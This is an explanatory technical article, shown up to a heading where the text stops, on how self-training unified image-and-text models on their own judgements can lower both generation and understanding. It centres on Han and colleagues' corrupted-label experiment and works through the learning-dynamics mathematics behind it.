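# When training a model on its own judgements makes it worse at both generating and understanding

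## How a model is trained on its own judgements

Developers usually fine-tune a generative model on examples that people have written or graded. In self-training, the model produces several candidate outputs, scores them itself, and learns from the ones it scored well. This saves the cost of human labels, but a model with poor judgement will train on bad outputs that it scored well. In models that handle both images and text, this can simultaneously worsen image generation and image understanding, which *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls co-degradation.

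In the basic procedure, the researchers start with about 6,000 text prompts from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that specify colours, shapes, textures and spatial relations. The model draws ten images for each prompt. The researchers then show each image to the same model, ask "Does this image describe the prompt?", and request a score of 1 for yes or 0 for no. Among the images that score 1, they keep the one for which the model gave that answer the highest probability. If none scores 1, the prompt goes into a discard pool. No person or second model looks at the images. The model then trains for 20 passes over the prompts paired with the images kept for them.

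Suppose a model is prompted to draw a red book to the left of a blue cup, but puts the book on the right. If it then judges that its picture matches the prompt, the picture enters the training set as a correct example of "left of". The later steps cannot distinguish this false acceptance from a good example.

### Models that both draw and read images

The loop requires a unified multimodal model, a single model that both produces images from text (generation) and answers questions about images (understanding). Most such models turn words and images into sequences of tokens, small units that a neural network processes in order. In generation, the network receives the prompt first and predicts the image, while in understanding it receives the image first and predicts text. The same prompt and image can therefore be given to the network in either order.

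Models vary widely in how much the two directions share. An image passes through an encoder, which converts pixels into tokens, and then through a backbone, the large network that does most of the computation. Early designs such as Chameleon used one encoder for both tasks. *Janus* (2024) split it in two, on the ground that a single encoder faces a trade-off. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), this is because answering questions about an image depends mostly on what it means, while drawing one requires fine visual detail. Some later designs also divide the backbone into separate pathways for each task. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) attributes this trend to conflicts between the tasks when they share one representation. But *HiUni* (2026) returns to one encoder and one backbone, and separates the tasks only at the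 output.

Systems at the far end of this range share nothing between generation and understanding. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unified models, puts these "agentic" systems, in which one model draws and a different one answers, in a separate class. The two models that Han and colleagues trained are closer to the middle. Show-o uses the same image tokens for both tasks. Janus-Pro, a successor to Janus, has separate encoders but a single language-model backbone. Han and colleagues updated only the shared backbone in each model and found that this was enough for substantial gains.

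### How a judgement becomes a change in the model

A verdict affects the model only when a training method uses it to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Here $y$ is the prompt, $x$ is an image, and $\pi_\theta(x \mid y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces $x$ from $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise a quantity called the loss.

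Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce chosen examples. With $x^+$ for the image that the judge chose, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(x^+ \mid y).$$

The training loss falls as the chosen image becomes more probable. Every example in the training set therefore trains the model to make its chosen image more probable, whether or not the example should have been included.

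Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs, and trains the model to favour a chosen image $x^+$ over a rejected one $x^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^+ \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^- \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid y)}\right).$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an image has become since training began. The loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it can fall even while the chosen image becomes less likely, as long as the rejected image's probability falls faster. Han and colleagues use the image for which the model put the highest probability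 on a score of 0 as $x^-$, and they add a small SFT term on the chosen image.

Reinforcement learning drops the fixed training set. The model keeps producing new outputs as it trains, each output receives a numerical reward, and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares outputs for the same prompt with one another. *EvoLM* (2026), a paper on language models that improve alongside their own grading criteria, gives its loss in one line. In the notation used so far it reads

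$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(y,x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x \mid y)\big],$$

where the advantage $A$ is the output's reward after normalisation within its group, in the usual form by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. An output that beats the average gains probability and one below it loses. It follows that a judge which says yes to every image in a group teaches nothing, because every advantage is then zero. A judge that wrongly approves one image out of sixteen, on the other hand, gives that image a large positive advantage.

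### Where the reward comes from when nobody supplies one

The yes/no verdict is only one form of internal supervision, the general name for labels or rewards that come from the model in training. Work on language models has produced two others, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort by how the reward arises. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. The unsupervised variety does without the answer key.)

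One is agreement among samples. The model answers the same question $N$ times, and each answer $a_i$ earns a majority-vote reward:

$$r(a_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer among } a_1, \dots, a_N,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If five samples out of eight give 12 and three give 14, the method rewards 12 even when the right answer is 14, because it assumes that consistent answers tend to be correct. It also needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so, as He and colleagues note, it suits mathematics but excludes many other tasks. Two drawings of the same prompt are never identical, so a plain vote over images makes little sense. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) instead tests the consistency of answers to questions about images. One role of the model proposes questions about unlabelled pictures, and another answers them and also evaluates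 what the generator draws.

The other is the model's confidence. A typical formula rewards low entropy, where entropy $H$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$r = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t .$$

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one continuation at each step scores close to zero, the maximum, even if its answer is wrong, because the formula has no term for correctness.

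In unified models, probabilities can do something more useful than this. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, score an image by how well the model could recover the prompt from it:

$$R(y,x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the prompt and $p$ is the probability that the understanding side assigns to each, given the image and the words before it. When the prompt asks for two cats and the picture has five, the probability of the word "Two" drops and pulls the score down. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) also rewards a unified model's images with the model's own token probabilities. These scores resemble confidence rewards in their arithmetic, but they tie the image to the words of the request, which an entropy reward does not do. They also give every image a slightly different score, so a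 group of sixteen almost never ends in a tie. Huang and colleagues prefer them to asking the model for a score directly, since direct scores are sensitive to how the judge happens to be calibrated. They still depend on what the model can see. A model that cannot tell left from right in a picture will find "left" about equally probable under both arrangements.

### The judge changes when the generator does

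In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is a separate network. Developers first train it on human preferences, then freeze its weights while the generator learns. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains chemistry models by checking whether a second model can reverse their output. It keeps the second model frozen because a judge that updates during training becomes "a moving target for the generator" and can destabilise learning. *EvoLM* also freezes its judge, and lets only the grading criteria evolve.

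In a unified model with a shared backbone, the same weights $\theta$ generate an image and judge it, so a training step aimed only at generation also changes the understanding the model uses to judge. Co-improvement means that both abilities get better after such training, and co-degradation means that both get worse.

If the model grades more than once, an early error can pass into later training data. In the basic loop of Han and colleagues, the model scores all the images before training starts, so if its judgement gets worse during training, the choice of data is not affected. They also tested an extended version, in which the model returns to the discarded prompts at the tenth pass, generates new images and scores them with its updated weights. From that point, the updated model selects part of its own training data. In reinforcement learning this happens throughout training, unless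 the developers score with a frozen copy of the model.

Developers can make a model's judging and generating less dependent on each other without using an outside judge. *Ask, Solve, Generate* freezes the whole backbone and trains only small added modules for each role, with a penalty for drifting from fixed reference versions. This protects the model's original abilities but limits how much it can change.

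### Measuring agreement and measuring judgement

Han and colleagues introduced two measures for following the two abilities. The non-unification score is the share of a model's own images that its judge rejects as not matching the prompt:

$$\text{Non-unification} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{I}\big[\,J_\theta(x,y) = 0\,\big].$$

$J_\theta(x,y)$ is the verdict, 1 or 0, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Unification is one minus this score. The highest score among six models was 58.47%, for VILA-U. The score depends heavily on the task. Janus-Pro rejected 43.33% of its own images on prompts about texture and 2.33% on prompts about non-spatial relations.

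A low score means that the generator and judge agree, which can happen because the images are good or because the judge approves nearly everything. Show-o is an example of the second case. On the position prompts in GenEval, a benchmark that scores images for simple properties of objects, Show-o got 28% right, but its own judge rejected only 2%. So around 70% of its images for these prompts were wrong by the benchmark's measure but accepted by its own judge. Han and colleagues caution that the score does not measure absolute performance.

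The win rate therefore brings in an outside judge, though only for evaluation. The researchers take images that the model drew before training and have it judge them twice, once with its old weights and once with its new ones. Where the two verdicts differ, they ask which agrees with Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a larger vision-language model:

$$\text{Win rate} = \frac{\#\{\text{verdict changed and the new one agrees with Qwen}\}}{\#\{\text{verdict changed}\}}.$$

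If the verdict changed on three images and the new verdict matches Qwen's on two, the win rate is two thirds. Because verdicts are binary, each change either corrects an error or introduces one, so a win rate of 50% means no net change and a lower one means that understanding got worse. If a share $c$ of all verdicts changed and the win rate is $W$, accuracy as measured against Qwen changes by $c(2W-1)$. For example, if a tenth of verdicts changed and the win rate is 60%, accuracy rises by two percentage points.

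This makes the win rate sensitive, and noisy when few verdicts change. Many of the values reported for Show-o are exactly 50% or 100%, as can happen when no verdicts change or only a handful do. Qwen's judgements are also imperfect. When Han and colleagues repeated an analysis with human raters in place of Qwen, the results differed by an average of 1.01% for easy prompts and 19.67% for hard ones, which involve implicit physical or scientific knowledge.

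### Training collapse and model collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for at least two different failures. Training collapse is a fall in true performance within one training run, often while the reward keeps rising. It is a known risk of optimising an imperfect reward and can occur with a single model. Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety over successive rounds, in which each model trains on data that earlier models generated. It can happen without a reward or a judge.

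Researchers do not all keep to this division. He and colleagues study single runs in which performance rises and then falls, and call the fall "model collapse". Researchers who apply the term to successive rounds also disagree about what it means. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the first formal account and notes that the field still has no general definition. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as an increase in average error on real data, whether any increase, a catastrophic one, or one without limit. Others concern the model's output, such as shrinking variety, the loss of rare cases, or material unlike anything in the original data. Another concerns whether extra data still improves the model as much as it used to.

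Whether a model counts as having collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues with an image generator, in which a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

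## The experiment in which generation and understanding declined together

The term "co-degradation" comes from the first version of the paper by Han and colleagues, which appeared on 22 July 2025 as *Self-Contradiction as Self-Improvement*. That version is mostly about training that improves the model, but its mathematical account of why generation and understanding improve together also implies that training on a prompt paired with a badly wrong image could make both worse. The researchers ran an experiment to test this.

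### The two sets of training images

The researchers used SFT to fine-tune each of two sizes of Janus-Pro, with roughly one billion and seven billion weights, on two sets of images. One set came from ordinary self-training and contained images that the model had drawn and its own judge had preferred to the alternatives. The other set paired every prompt with the same corrupted image, a single image token repeated throughout. Requests for a dog in front of a chair and a bird behind a tree would therefore have the same target, a picture with nothing recognisable in it.

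When the chosen image is always the same, a model minimizes the SFT loss by ignoring the prompt and drawing that image every time. A model could not learn from the corrupted set what a dog looks like or what "behind" means.

Han and colleagues describe the self-trained set as having correct labels, but "correct" only means that the model's own judge preferred them, so the set includes any bad images the judge let through. The experiment therefore compares ordinary self-training, with its usual mistakes, to training in which every label is worthless.

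The researchers then measured generation, understanding and unification. For generation, they used a score based on UniDet, an object detector that T2I-CompBench++ uses to check whether the requested objects appear in the requested arrangement. For understanding, they used the win rate against Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Neither training set included examples of interpreting an image. Janus-Pro has separate encoders for generation and understanding, so any change in its understanding must have come through the shared backbone.

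### What happened to each ability

After training on the corrupted images, the 1B model was worse at both generation and understanding. The 7B model declined mainly in generation, while its understanding stayed more stable. Yet unification, the one measure that needs no outside judge, appeared to improve in both models.

Han and colleagues show these results only as plots, and their discussion gives no numbers. They call the 1B model's co-degradation "significant", but the discussion mentions no statistical test or repeat runs. Readers can learn from it the direction of each change and the contrast between the two models, but not how much understanding the 1B model lost.

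The fall in generation is unsurprising, because a model that learned the corrupted set perfectly would draw the same empty picture for every prompt, and an object detector would find nothing in it. Even a model that learned only partly from these labels should get worse at drawing what people ask for, and both model sizes did.

The fall in the 1B model's understanding is the more interesting result, because the training did not aim at it, but it is also harder to measure, because the win rate is noisy when few verdicts change. The same version of the paper breaks down the changed verdicts for Janus-Pro after ordinary self-training, in percentages that fit a test set of 300 images. If the set was that size, SFT changed 28 verdicts. Fifteen of the new verdicts agreed with Qwen and 13 did not, a win rate of about 54%. DPO changed 19, ten for the better and nine for the worse. If 28 changed verdicts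 were coin flips, the win rate would typically land about nine points above or below 50%.

Corrupted training may well have changed many more verdicts than this, which would make the estimate for the 1B model firmer, but the discussion does not give the count. The same uncertainty applies to the 7B model. Its "more stable" understanding could mean that few of its verdicts changed, or that many changed and the gains and losses cancelled out.

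"Understanding" also has a narrow meaning here. The win rate measures whether the model can tell if an image it drew earlier matches the prompt, not whether it can count objects, read a chart or answer questions about a photograph. A model could do worse on this measure without its perception getting worse, if training had only made it more likely to answer yes. In later work on ordinary self-training, the researchers tested Janus-Pro-7B on five general benchmarks of image understanding. Running the same benchmarks on the 1B model after corrupted training would help show whether it had lost some general ability or had only become a worse judge of its own pictures.

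### Why the larger model held up better

Han and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sizes to the models' priors, meaning what each had learned before fine-tuning. This is plausible, because a model that had better learned how words and images correspond might retain that knowledge through a short period of bad training.

Another possible explanation is that the same labels changed the smaller model more. If the 7B model's generation also declined less, its steadier understanding might reflect a smaller change overall, and would not show that understanding is better protected in large models. One could test this by training both models until their generation had fallen by the same amount and then comparing their understanding. The experiment covers only two sizes from one family and one kind of corruption, so it cannot establish a general relation between size and risk. It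 also does not show what would happen in a model such as Show-o, which uses the same image tokens for both tasks, so damage could spread between them in more ways.

### How far the corrupted labels resemble a model's own mistakes

The most important limitation is that the researchers, rather than a judge, chose the bad labels. Self-training would produce the same data only if the generator drew the empty picture for every prompt and the judge approved it each time and ranked it above the other candidates.

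A typical false acceptance is much milder than the corrupted image. A picture with the red book on the wrong side of the blue cup teaches the model the wrong meaning of "left" but the right meanings of "red", "book", "blue" and "cup", whereas the corrupted image teaches it the wrong meanings of all five words.

The procedure in the first version also had a safeguard against the most lenient judges, though the researchers did not present it as one. It could build preference pairs only from prompts for which the judge had accepted some images and rejected others. With the original Janus-Pro, only 49.7% of prompts about three-dimensional arrangement met this condition. A judge that approved every image would leave no pairs to train on. A judge can therefore do harm in this procedure only if it accepts some images for a prompt, rejects others, and gets some of those judgements wrong.

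Selective errors could still do damage. A judge that cannot tell front from back may approve the wrong arrangement on many prompts, and those examples would all push the model in the same direction. The corrupted set is a fair model of this danger because its labels are also consistently wrong. But it doesn't show how much consistent error a model can tolerate when the rest of the picture is right.

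Later results from Han and colleagues provide a rough check on whether self-judged data has the same effect. They trained Janus-Pro-7B and Show-o on the models' own judgements using SFT, DPO, and an extended form of each that returns to unused prompts at the tenth pass. They then scored the models on fifteen categories of prompt from three benchmarks. In three of the 120 combinations of model, method and category, generation ended below its starting level and the win rate was below 50%.

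Their tables also include two systems that learned from outside rewards: T2I-R1, built on Janus-Pro, and HermesFlow, built on Show-o. Generation and understanding both fell in two of the 30 combinations for these systems. The five cases are as follows.

| Training | Category | Generation score, before and after | Win rate | Share of own images rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B, DPO on its own verdicts | Spatial relations | 16.81, 16.49 | 41.67% | 31.00%, 30.00% |
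| Janus-Pro-7B, extended DPO on its own verdicts | Spatial relations | 16.81, 15.74 | 42.86% | 31.00%, 32.33% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, extended DPO on its own verdicts | Colour attributes | 71.00, 69.00 | 43.33% | 20.00%, 20.00% |
| T2I-R1, outside rewards | Counting | 61.50, 58.75 | 0% | 2.50%, 7.50% |
| HermesFlow, outside rewards | Spatial relations | 39.31, 38.45 | 0% | 4.67%, 4.00% |

These declines are small, and most could be noise. In the first row, for example, a win rate of 41.67% would result from five good changes out of twelve. Joint declines were also no more common with self-judgement than with outside rewards, although there are too few cases for a precise comparison. These figures show little if any sign that self-judged training affected the 7B model the way the corrupted labels affected the 1B model.

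However, the comparison tables do not include Janus-Pro-1B, the only model in which the researchers reported clear co-degradation. One would most expect self-judgement to go wrong in a small model with a weak judge.

### What the researchers concluded

Han and colleagues concluded that co-degradation occurs mainly in smaller models that train on severely corrupted data. They believed that larger models are harmed less by poor supervision and are less likely to produce poor data. They therefore treated co-improvement as the more common outcome and spent the rest of the paper on how to use it.

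The experiment supports the claim about withstanding poor supervision, though it tested only two models. It doesn't show which models produce poor data, because neither model produced the corrupted images. Larger models may well produce less of it, since they generally draw and judge better. But the researchers' reassurance depends a good deal on this claim, and they could easily have tested it directly by letting the 1B model select its own training images and having people or a stronger model count the false acceptances.

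They advise having an outside model check the data before training, and report that Qwen can reliably identify the corrupted samples. These samples are easy to identify because a picture with nothing in it matches no ordinary prompt, and Janus-Pro's own judge might have rejected them too. An outside check would be more useful for catching plausible pictures with subtle faults, but Qwen's disagreements with human raters on hard prompts suggest that it is less reliable at this.

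For the 7B model under normal conditions, using an outside judge made only a modest difference. When Qwen, rather than Janus-Pro-7B itself, chose the SFT images, the average generation score on T2I-CompBench++ after training was 44.78, against 43.29 with the model's own choices. The win rate was slightly lower with Qwen's choices, at 55.47% against 58.39%. So the images that the 7B model picked for itself were nearly as useful as those a much larger model picked, and much better than the corrupted set.

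The researchers acknowledged that an outside check makes training depend on a stronger model again, which self-training is meant to avoid. They left open whether a signal inside the model could give the same warning.

### The revised version of the paper

On 25 September 2025 the researchers posted a revision titled *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, which became the basis of their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They had warned of co-degradation in the abstract of the first version, but the conference abstract reports co-improvement and does not mention co-degradation. The four findings listed on the project page cover the gap between the two abilities, the benefits of self-training, co-improvement and the use of harder prompts, but not co-degradation.

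The revision omits the corrupted-label experiment from both its main text and its appendices. The last appendix contains three other experiments: one on which parts of the model to update, one on when to return to unused prompts, and the comparison with Qwen's choices. The revision keeps the argument that a training step tends to move generation and understanding in the same direction, extends it to DPO, and applies it to cases in which both improve.

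No other group is known to have replicated the experiment. The direct evidence that a unified model can lose both abilities in this way still comes from Janus-Pro-1B and one artificial set of labels, as reported in the July version of the paper.

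## Why one bad training pair can lower both abilities

Janus-Pro-1B became worse at judging its own pictures after being trained only to generate them. Han and colleagues attribute this to the weights that the two tasks share. They argue that a training step that makes the right picture less probable for a prompt will usually also make the model less likely to connect that picture with the prompt. The mathematics shows that whether both decline depends on which other prompts the step affects.

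### How a step on one example changes other outputs

The argument starts from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), which examines how one training step on one example changes a language model's predictions for a different example. Ren and Sutherland call this relation learning dynamics.

Take a model that chooses among a short list of possible images. For a prompt $y$ it computes a score for each image, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the vector of logits $z(y)$ into probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid y)$ that add up to one. Developers now take one step of SFT on a training prompt $y_u$ paired with an image $x_u$. The loss pushes on the logits for $y_u$ in proportion to the residual, which is the predicted probabilities minus the target:

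$$r_u = \pi(\cdot \mid y_u) - e_{x_u}.$$

Here $e_{x_u}$ is a vector with 1 for the training image and 0 for every other image. The residual is negative for the training image, whose logit has to rise, and positive for the others.

Training can't move the logits directly, only the weights. If $J(y_u)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, J(y_u)^\top r_u$. Those weights also produce the logits for every other prompt. For a prompt $y$ that was not in the step, the logits therefore change by approximately

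$$\Delta z(y) \approx -\eta\, J(y)\,J(y_u)^\top r_u = -\eta\, K(y, y_u)\, r_u .$$

It remains to turn a change in logits into a change in probability. An image becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the average, weighted by the current probabilities. This gives the full one-step formula for an image $x$ under prompt $y$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(x \mid y) = -\eta\,\big(e_x - \pi(\cdot \mid y)\big)^\top K(y, y_u)\,\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_u) - e_{x_u}\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

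The last term collects everything that becomes negligible when the step is small.

The matrix $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, called empirical because it is computed from an actual network at its current weights. Each entry compares the direction in which the weights would move to raise some logit for $y$ with the direction that would raise some logit for $y_u$. If the two directions match, training on $y_u$ carries over to $y$. If no weight influenced the output for both prompts, the kernel would be zero and the training step on $y_u$ would not change the output for $y$. Ren and Sutherland treat the size of the kernel as a model-specific measure of how similar two inputs are.

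Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 makes the network more confident in "4" for other 4s, but also for 9s, because the two digits look alike. Over many steps, 4s and 9s keep raising each other's probabilities, as do 5s and 3s. They suggest that some hallucinations in language models arise the same way, when a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned as the answer to another.

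### From drawing to reading

The formula above is half of Proposition 1 in Han and colleagues' paper. $\Delta G(x \mid y)$ is the change in the log-probability of drawing $x$ when asked for $y$. The July version of the paper treats an image as a single outcome, as here. The September revision breaks the image into tokens and adds up the influence of every position in the training image on every position in the other image, but the reasoning is the same.

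To get from drawing to reading, they use Bayes' rule. If all prompts are equally likely to begin with, the probability that an image came from prompt $y$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(x \mid y')}.$$

On this definition, a model understands a picture of a cat if it would draw that picture more readily for "a cat" than for other prompts. A training step changes both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Taking logarithms and keeping the first-order terms gives the other half of the proposition:

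$$\Delta U(y \mid x) = \sum_{y' \neq y} w(y' \mid x)\,\big[\Delta G(x \mid y) - \Delta G(x \mid y')\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

The sum runs over the rival prompts, and the weight $w(y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the image came from that rival, as judged before the step. A rival that would almost never produce the image gets very little weight.

The model therefore gets worse at understanding the pair when the picture's log-probability falls more under its own prompt than it does, on weighted average, under the rivals. Han and colleagues argue that the rival terms are often small. If the training prompt closely resembles $y$ but not the rivals, the step barely changes the picture's log-probability under the rivals, so $\Delta U$ has the same sign as $\Delta G$.

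When both changes are negative and $x$ is a wrong picture for $y$, the model draws that mistake less often and is less likely to accept it, which is how Han and colleagues explain co-improvement. If $x$ is the right picture, the same two decreases are co-degradation.

### A worked example

The kernel is easiest to handle when the logits are a linear function of some fixed description of the prompt. Then it reduces to a single number $k$, the similarity of the two prompts, and the generation change is a product of three things:

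$$\Delta G(x \mid y) \approx \eta\; k(y, y_u)\,\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y) - e_x\big)\cdot\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_u) - e_{x_u}\big).$$

Suppose there are three possible images: a cat, a dog and noise. The target prompt asks for a cat, and the model assigns them probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The training prompt is a slightly different request for a cat, with the same probabilities. The similarity of the two prompts is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1.

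The residual for the cat image under the target prompt is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). If the training pair wrongly contains noise, its residual is (0.6, 0.3, −0.9), and the dot product of the two is −0.24 + 0.09 − 0.09 = −0.24. Multiplying by 0.1 and 0.9 gives a change in log-probability of −0.0216. The probability of drawing a cat falls from 0.6 to about 0.587, even though the training step didn't use the target prompt. If the training pair contains the cat image instead, the dot product is 0.26 and the log-probability rises by 0.0234.

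The example for understanding adds one rival prompt, a request for a dog, under which the model gives the images probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). To interpret the cat image, the model compares its probabilities under the two prompts, 0.6 and 0.2. The rival's weight is therefore 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the correct reading has probability 0.75. After a training step on noise, the dot product for the cat image under the rival prompt is −0.36. If the rival's similarity to the training prompt is 0.3, the cat image loses 0.0108 under the rival and 0.0216 under its own prompt. The change in understanding is 0.25 × (−0.0216 + 0.0108) = −0.0027, so both abilities fall.

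With a rival similarity of 0.7, the rival loses 0.0252, more than the target does. Understanding therefore improves slightly, by 0.0009, while generation gets worse. The same calculation for a step on the cat image gives the rest of the table.

| Image in the training pair | Rival's similarity to the training prompt | Change in drawing the cat | Change in reading the cat correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
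| Noise | 0.3 | −0.0216 | −0.0027 |
| Noise | 0.7 | −0.0216 | +0.0009 |
| Cat | 0.3 | +0.0234 | +0.0018 |
| Cat | 0.7 | +0.0234 | −0.0036 |

As the last row shows, even a good training pair can make the model worse at recognizing a cat, because it also makes the model more likely to produce the cat image when asked for a dog.

In the revision, Han and colleagues argue that generation and understanding move together when the kernel between the training prompt and the target prompt is at least as large as the kernel between the training prompt and the rivals. The second row meets this condition, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, yet the two abilities do not move together. The residuals also matter, because a cat is an unlikely picture for the rival prompt, and the same push changes the log-probability of an unlikely picture more. With these numbers, both abilities fall only if the rival's similarity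 is below 0.6. The target prompt has to be closer to the training prompt than the rival is by a clear margin, which depends on the model's current predictions.

In the experiment with corrupted labels, every prompt had the same worthless target, so the rival prompts were trained on it too, and the joint fall was not just a matter of luck. The example in the second row can be extended with a second pair that matches the rival prompt with noise, using a similarity of 0.7 between the rival and the target and 1 between the rival and itself. Training the rival on noise takes probability mainly from the dog, the most likely image under that prompt, so the cat's share under the rival rises. The combined changes are −0.0188 for drawing the cat and −0.0044 for reading it, so both abilities fall even though the prompts are close together. In the limit, if each image had the same probability under every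 prompt, Bayes' rule could not distinguish the prompts, and the probability of the correct reading would drop from 0.75 to 0.5, a guess between two prompts.

### What a typical false acceptance would do

Suppose the judge approves a picture with the red book on the wrong side of the blue cup. The closest rival prompt is the one that swaps "left" for "right". The two prompts share nearly every word, so they are probably very similar, and the link between the two abilities is weakest when prompts are very similar.

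Suppose a model puts the book on the left 60% of the time when the prompt says "left" and 40% of the time when it says "right". The two prompts have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself. The judge wrongly approves a picture with the book on the right for the "left" prompt, and the model takes one training step on this pair with the same learning rate as before.

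As expected, generation gets worse. The log-probability of the correct picture under the "left" prompt falls by 0.048. In understanding, the probability of reading the wrong picture as "left" rises from 0.40 to about 0.407, but the probability of reading the correct picture as "left" also rises, from 0.60 to about 0.604. The model has become more likely to read either picture as "left", and the increase is larger for the picture it was wrongly trained on.

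For realistic mistakes, the proposition gives only weak reason to expect a model to misread pictures it used to read correctly. It gives stronger reason to expect the judge to become more confident in the mistake it has just made. If that happened, the win rate would fall on bad pictures and might rise on good ones, so the overall change would depend on how many of each the test contains.

### Training on preference pairs

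DPO adds a second push, away from the rejected image. Han and colleagues extend the proposition to this case in the revision, and in the linear case it simplifies further. The model's predictions for the training prompt cancel out, and what remains is the difference between the two target vectors:

$$\Delta G(x \mid y) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\alpha)\; k(y,y_u)\,\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y) - e_x\big)\cdot\big(e_{x_u^-} - e_{x_u^+}\big).$$

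Here $\alpha$ is the margin by which the model favours the chosen image, relative to the reference model. It starts at zero, where $\sigma(-\alpha)$ is one half, and the push weakens as the margin grows.

If the judge gets a pair the wrong way round under DPO, choosing noise and rejecting the cat, the dot product is −0.5, about twice the size of the −0.24 for SFT on noise. But the factors multiplying it make the update smaller. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the cat image loses only 0.00225 in the first step, about a tenth of what it loses under SFT at the same learning rate. Smaller updates would reduce both the harm from bad pairs and the benefit from good ones. The results on Janus-Pro-7B are consistent with this. Self-training raised its average generation score on T2I-CompBench++ by 8.08 points with SFT and by only 0.23 with DPO, though the two runs also differed in other ways, so this is only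 a rough check.

DPO also carries a risk that Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an already improbable output frees little probability, but it makes most other outputs less probable too, sometimes including the chosen one. The output that was already most probable gains what they lose. If that output is a mistake, the model makes it more often, even when the judge labelled the pair correctly.

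In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) counter this effect in vision-language models with a version of DPO that pushes down less on rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. On a standard captioning test with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this version averaged 142.6 over five runs on a measure of caption quality, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. Self-training on a model's own pictures is less exposed to this effect at first, because a picture the model has just drawn is not improbable. But if the pairs stay fixed, the rejected pictures become less probable as training goes on.

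*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and uses a simplified model to identify which tokens would do harm before the weights change. These extensions suggest that the first half of the proposition, about how changing one output affects others, is well supported. They provide no evidence on whether those effects carry over from generation to understanding.

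### Where Bayes' rule does the work

That step is the weakest part of the argument. The proposition defines understanding by applying Bayes' rule to the generator, so some connection between the two is built into the definition. If one network drew images and a separate network read them, with no shared weights, any change to the drawing network would still change "understanding" as defined, even though the reading network would be exactly as good as before.

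A unified model does read with many of the weights it draws with, but it reads in a separate pass. Nothing forces the probabilities from that pass to agree with the ones that Bayes' rule would derive from drawing. One can apply Ren and Sutherland's formula to the reading pass directly, without Bayes' rule:

$$\Delta \log \pi_{\text{read}}(y \mid x) \approx -\eta\,\big(e_y - \pi_{\text{read}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)^\top K_{\text{read,draw}}(x, y_u)\,\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_u) - e_{x_u}\big).$$

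The effect on understanding depends on the kernel in this version, which compares understanding one image with generating another. If the two tasks use separate parts of the network, the kernel is close to zero and understanding barely changes. If they share weights but use them differently, it could be positive or negative. Proposition 1 contains only kernels that compare generating one image with generating another, so we can't use it to determine how understanding changes.

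Han and colleagues derive their result for models with shared image tokens, such as Show-o, and argue from empirical evidence that it also holds for Janus-Pro. They do not know why the two tasks come to share a kernel, and leave that question to research on the models' internal mechanisms.

The proposition concerns the probability that the model would write out the prompt when shown the image, but in the experiments the model gives a yes/no verdict. Han and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the verdict is yes if the probability of the prompt exceeds some threshold. This simplification is not very realistic, because a long prompt is far less probable than a short one however well each matches its picture. It also leaves out any general shift towards answering yes.

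### One step and many steps

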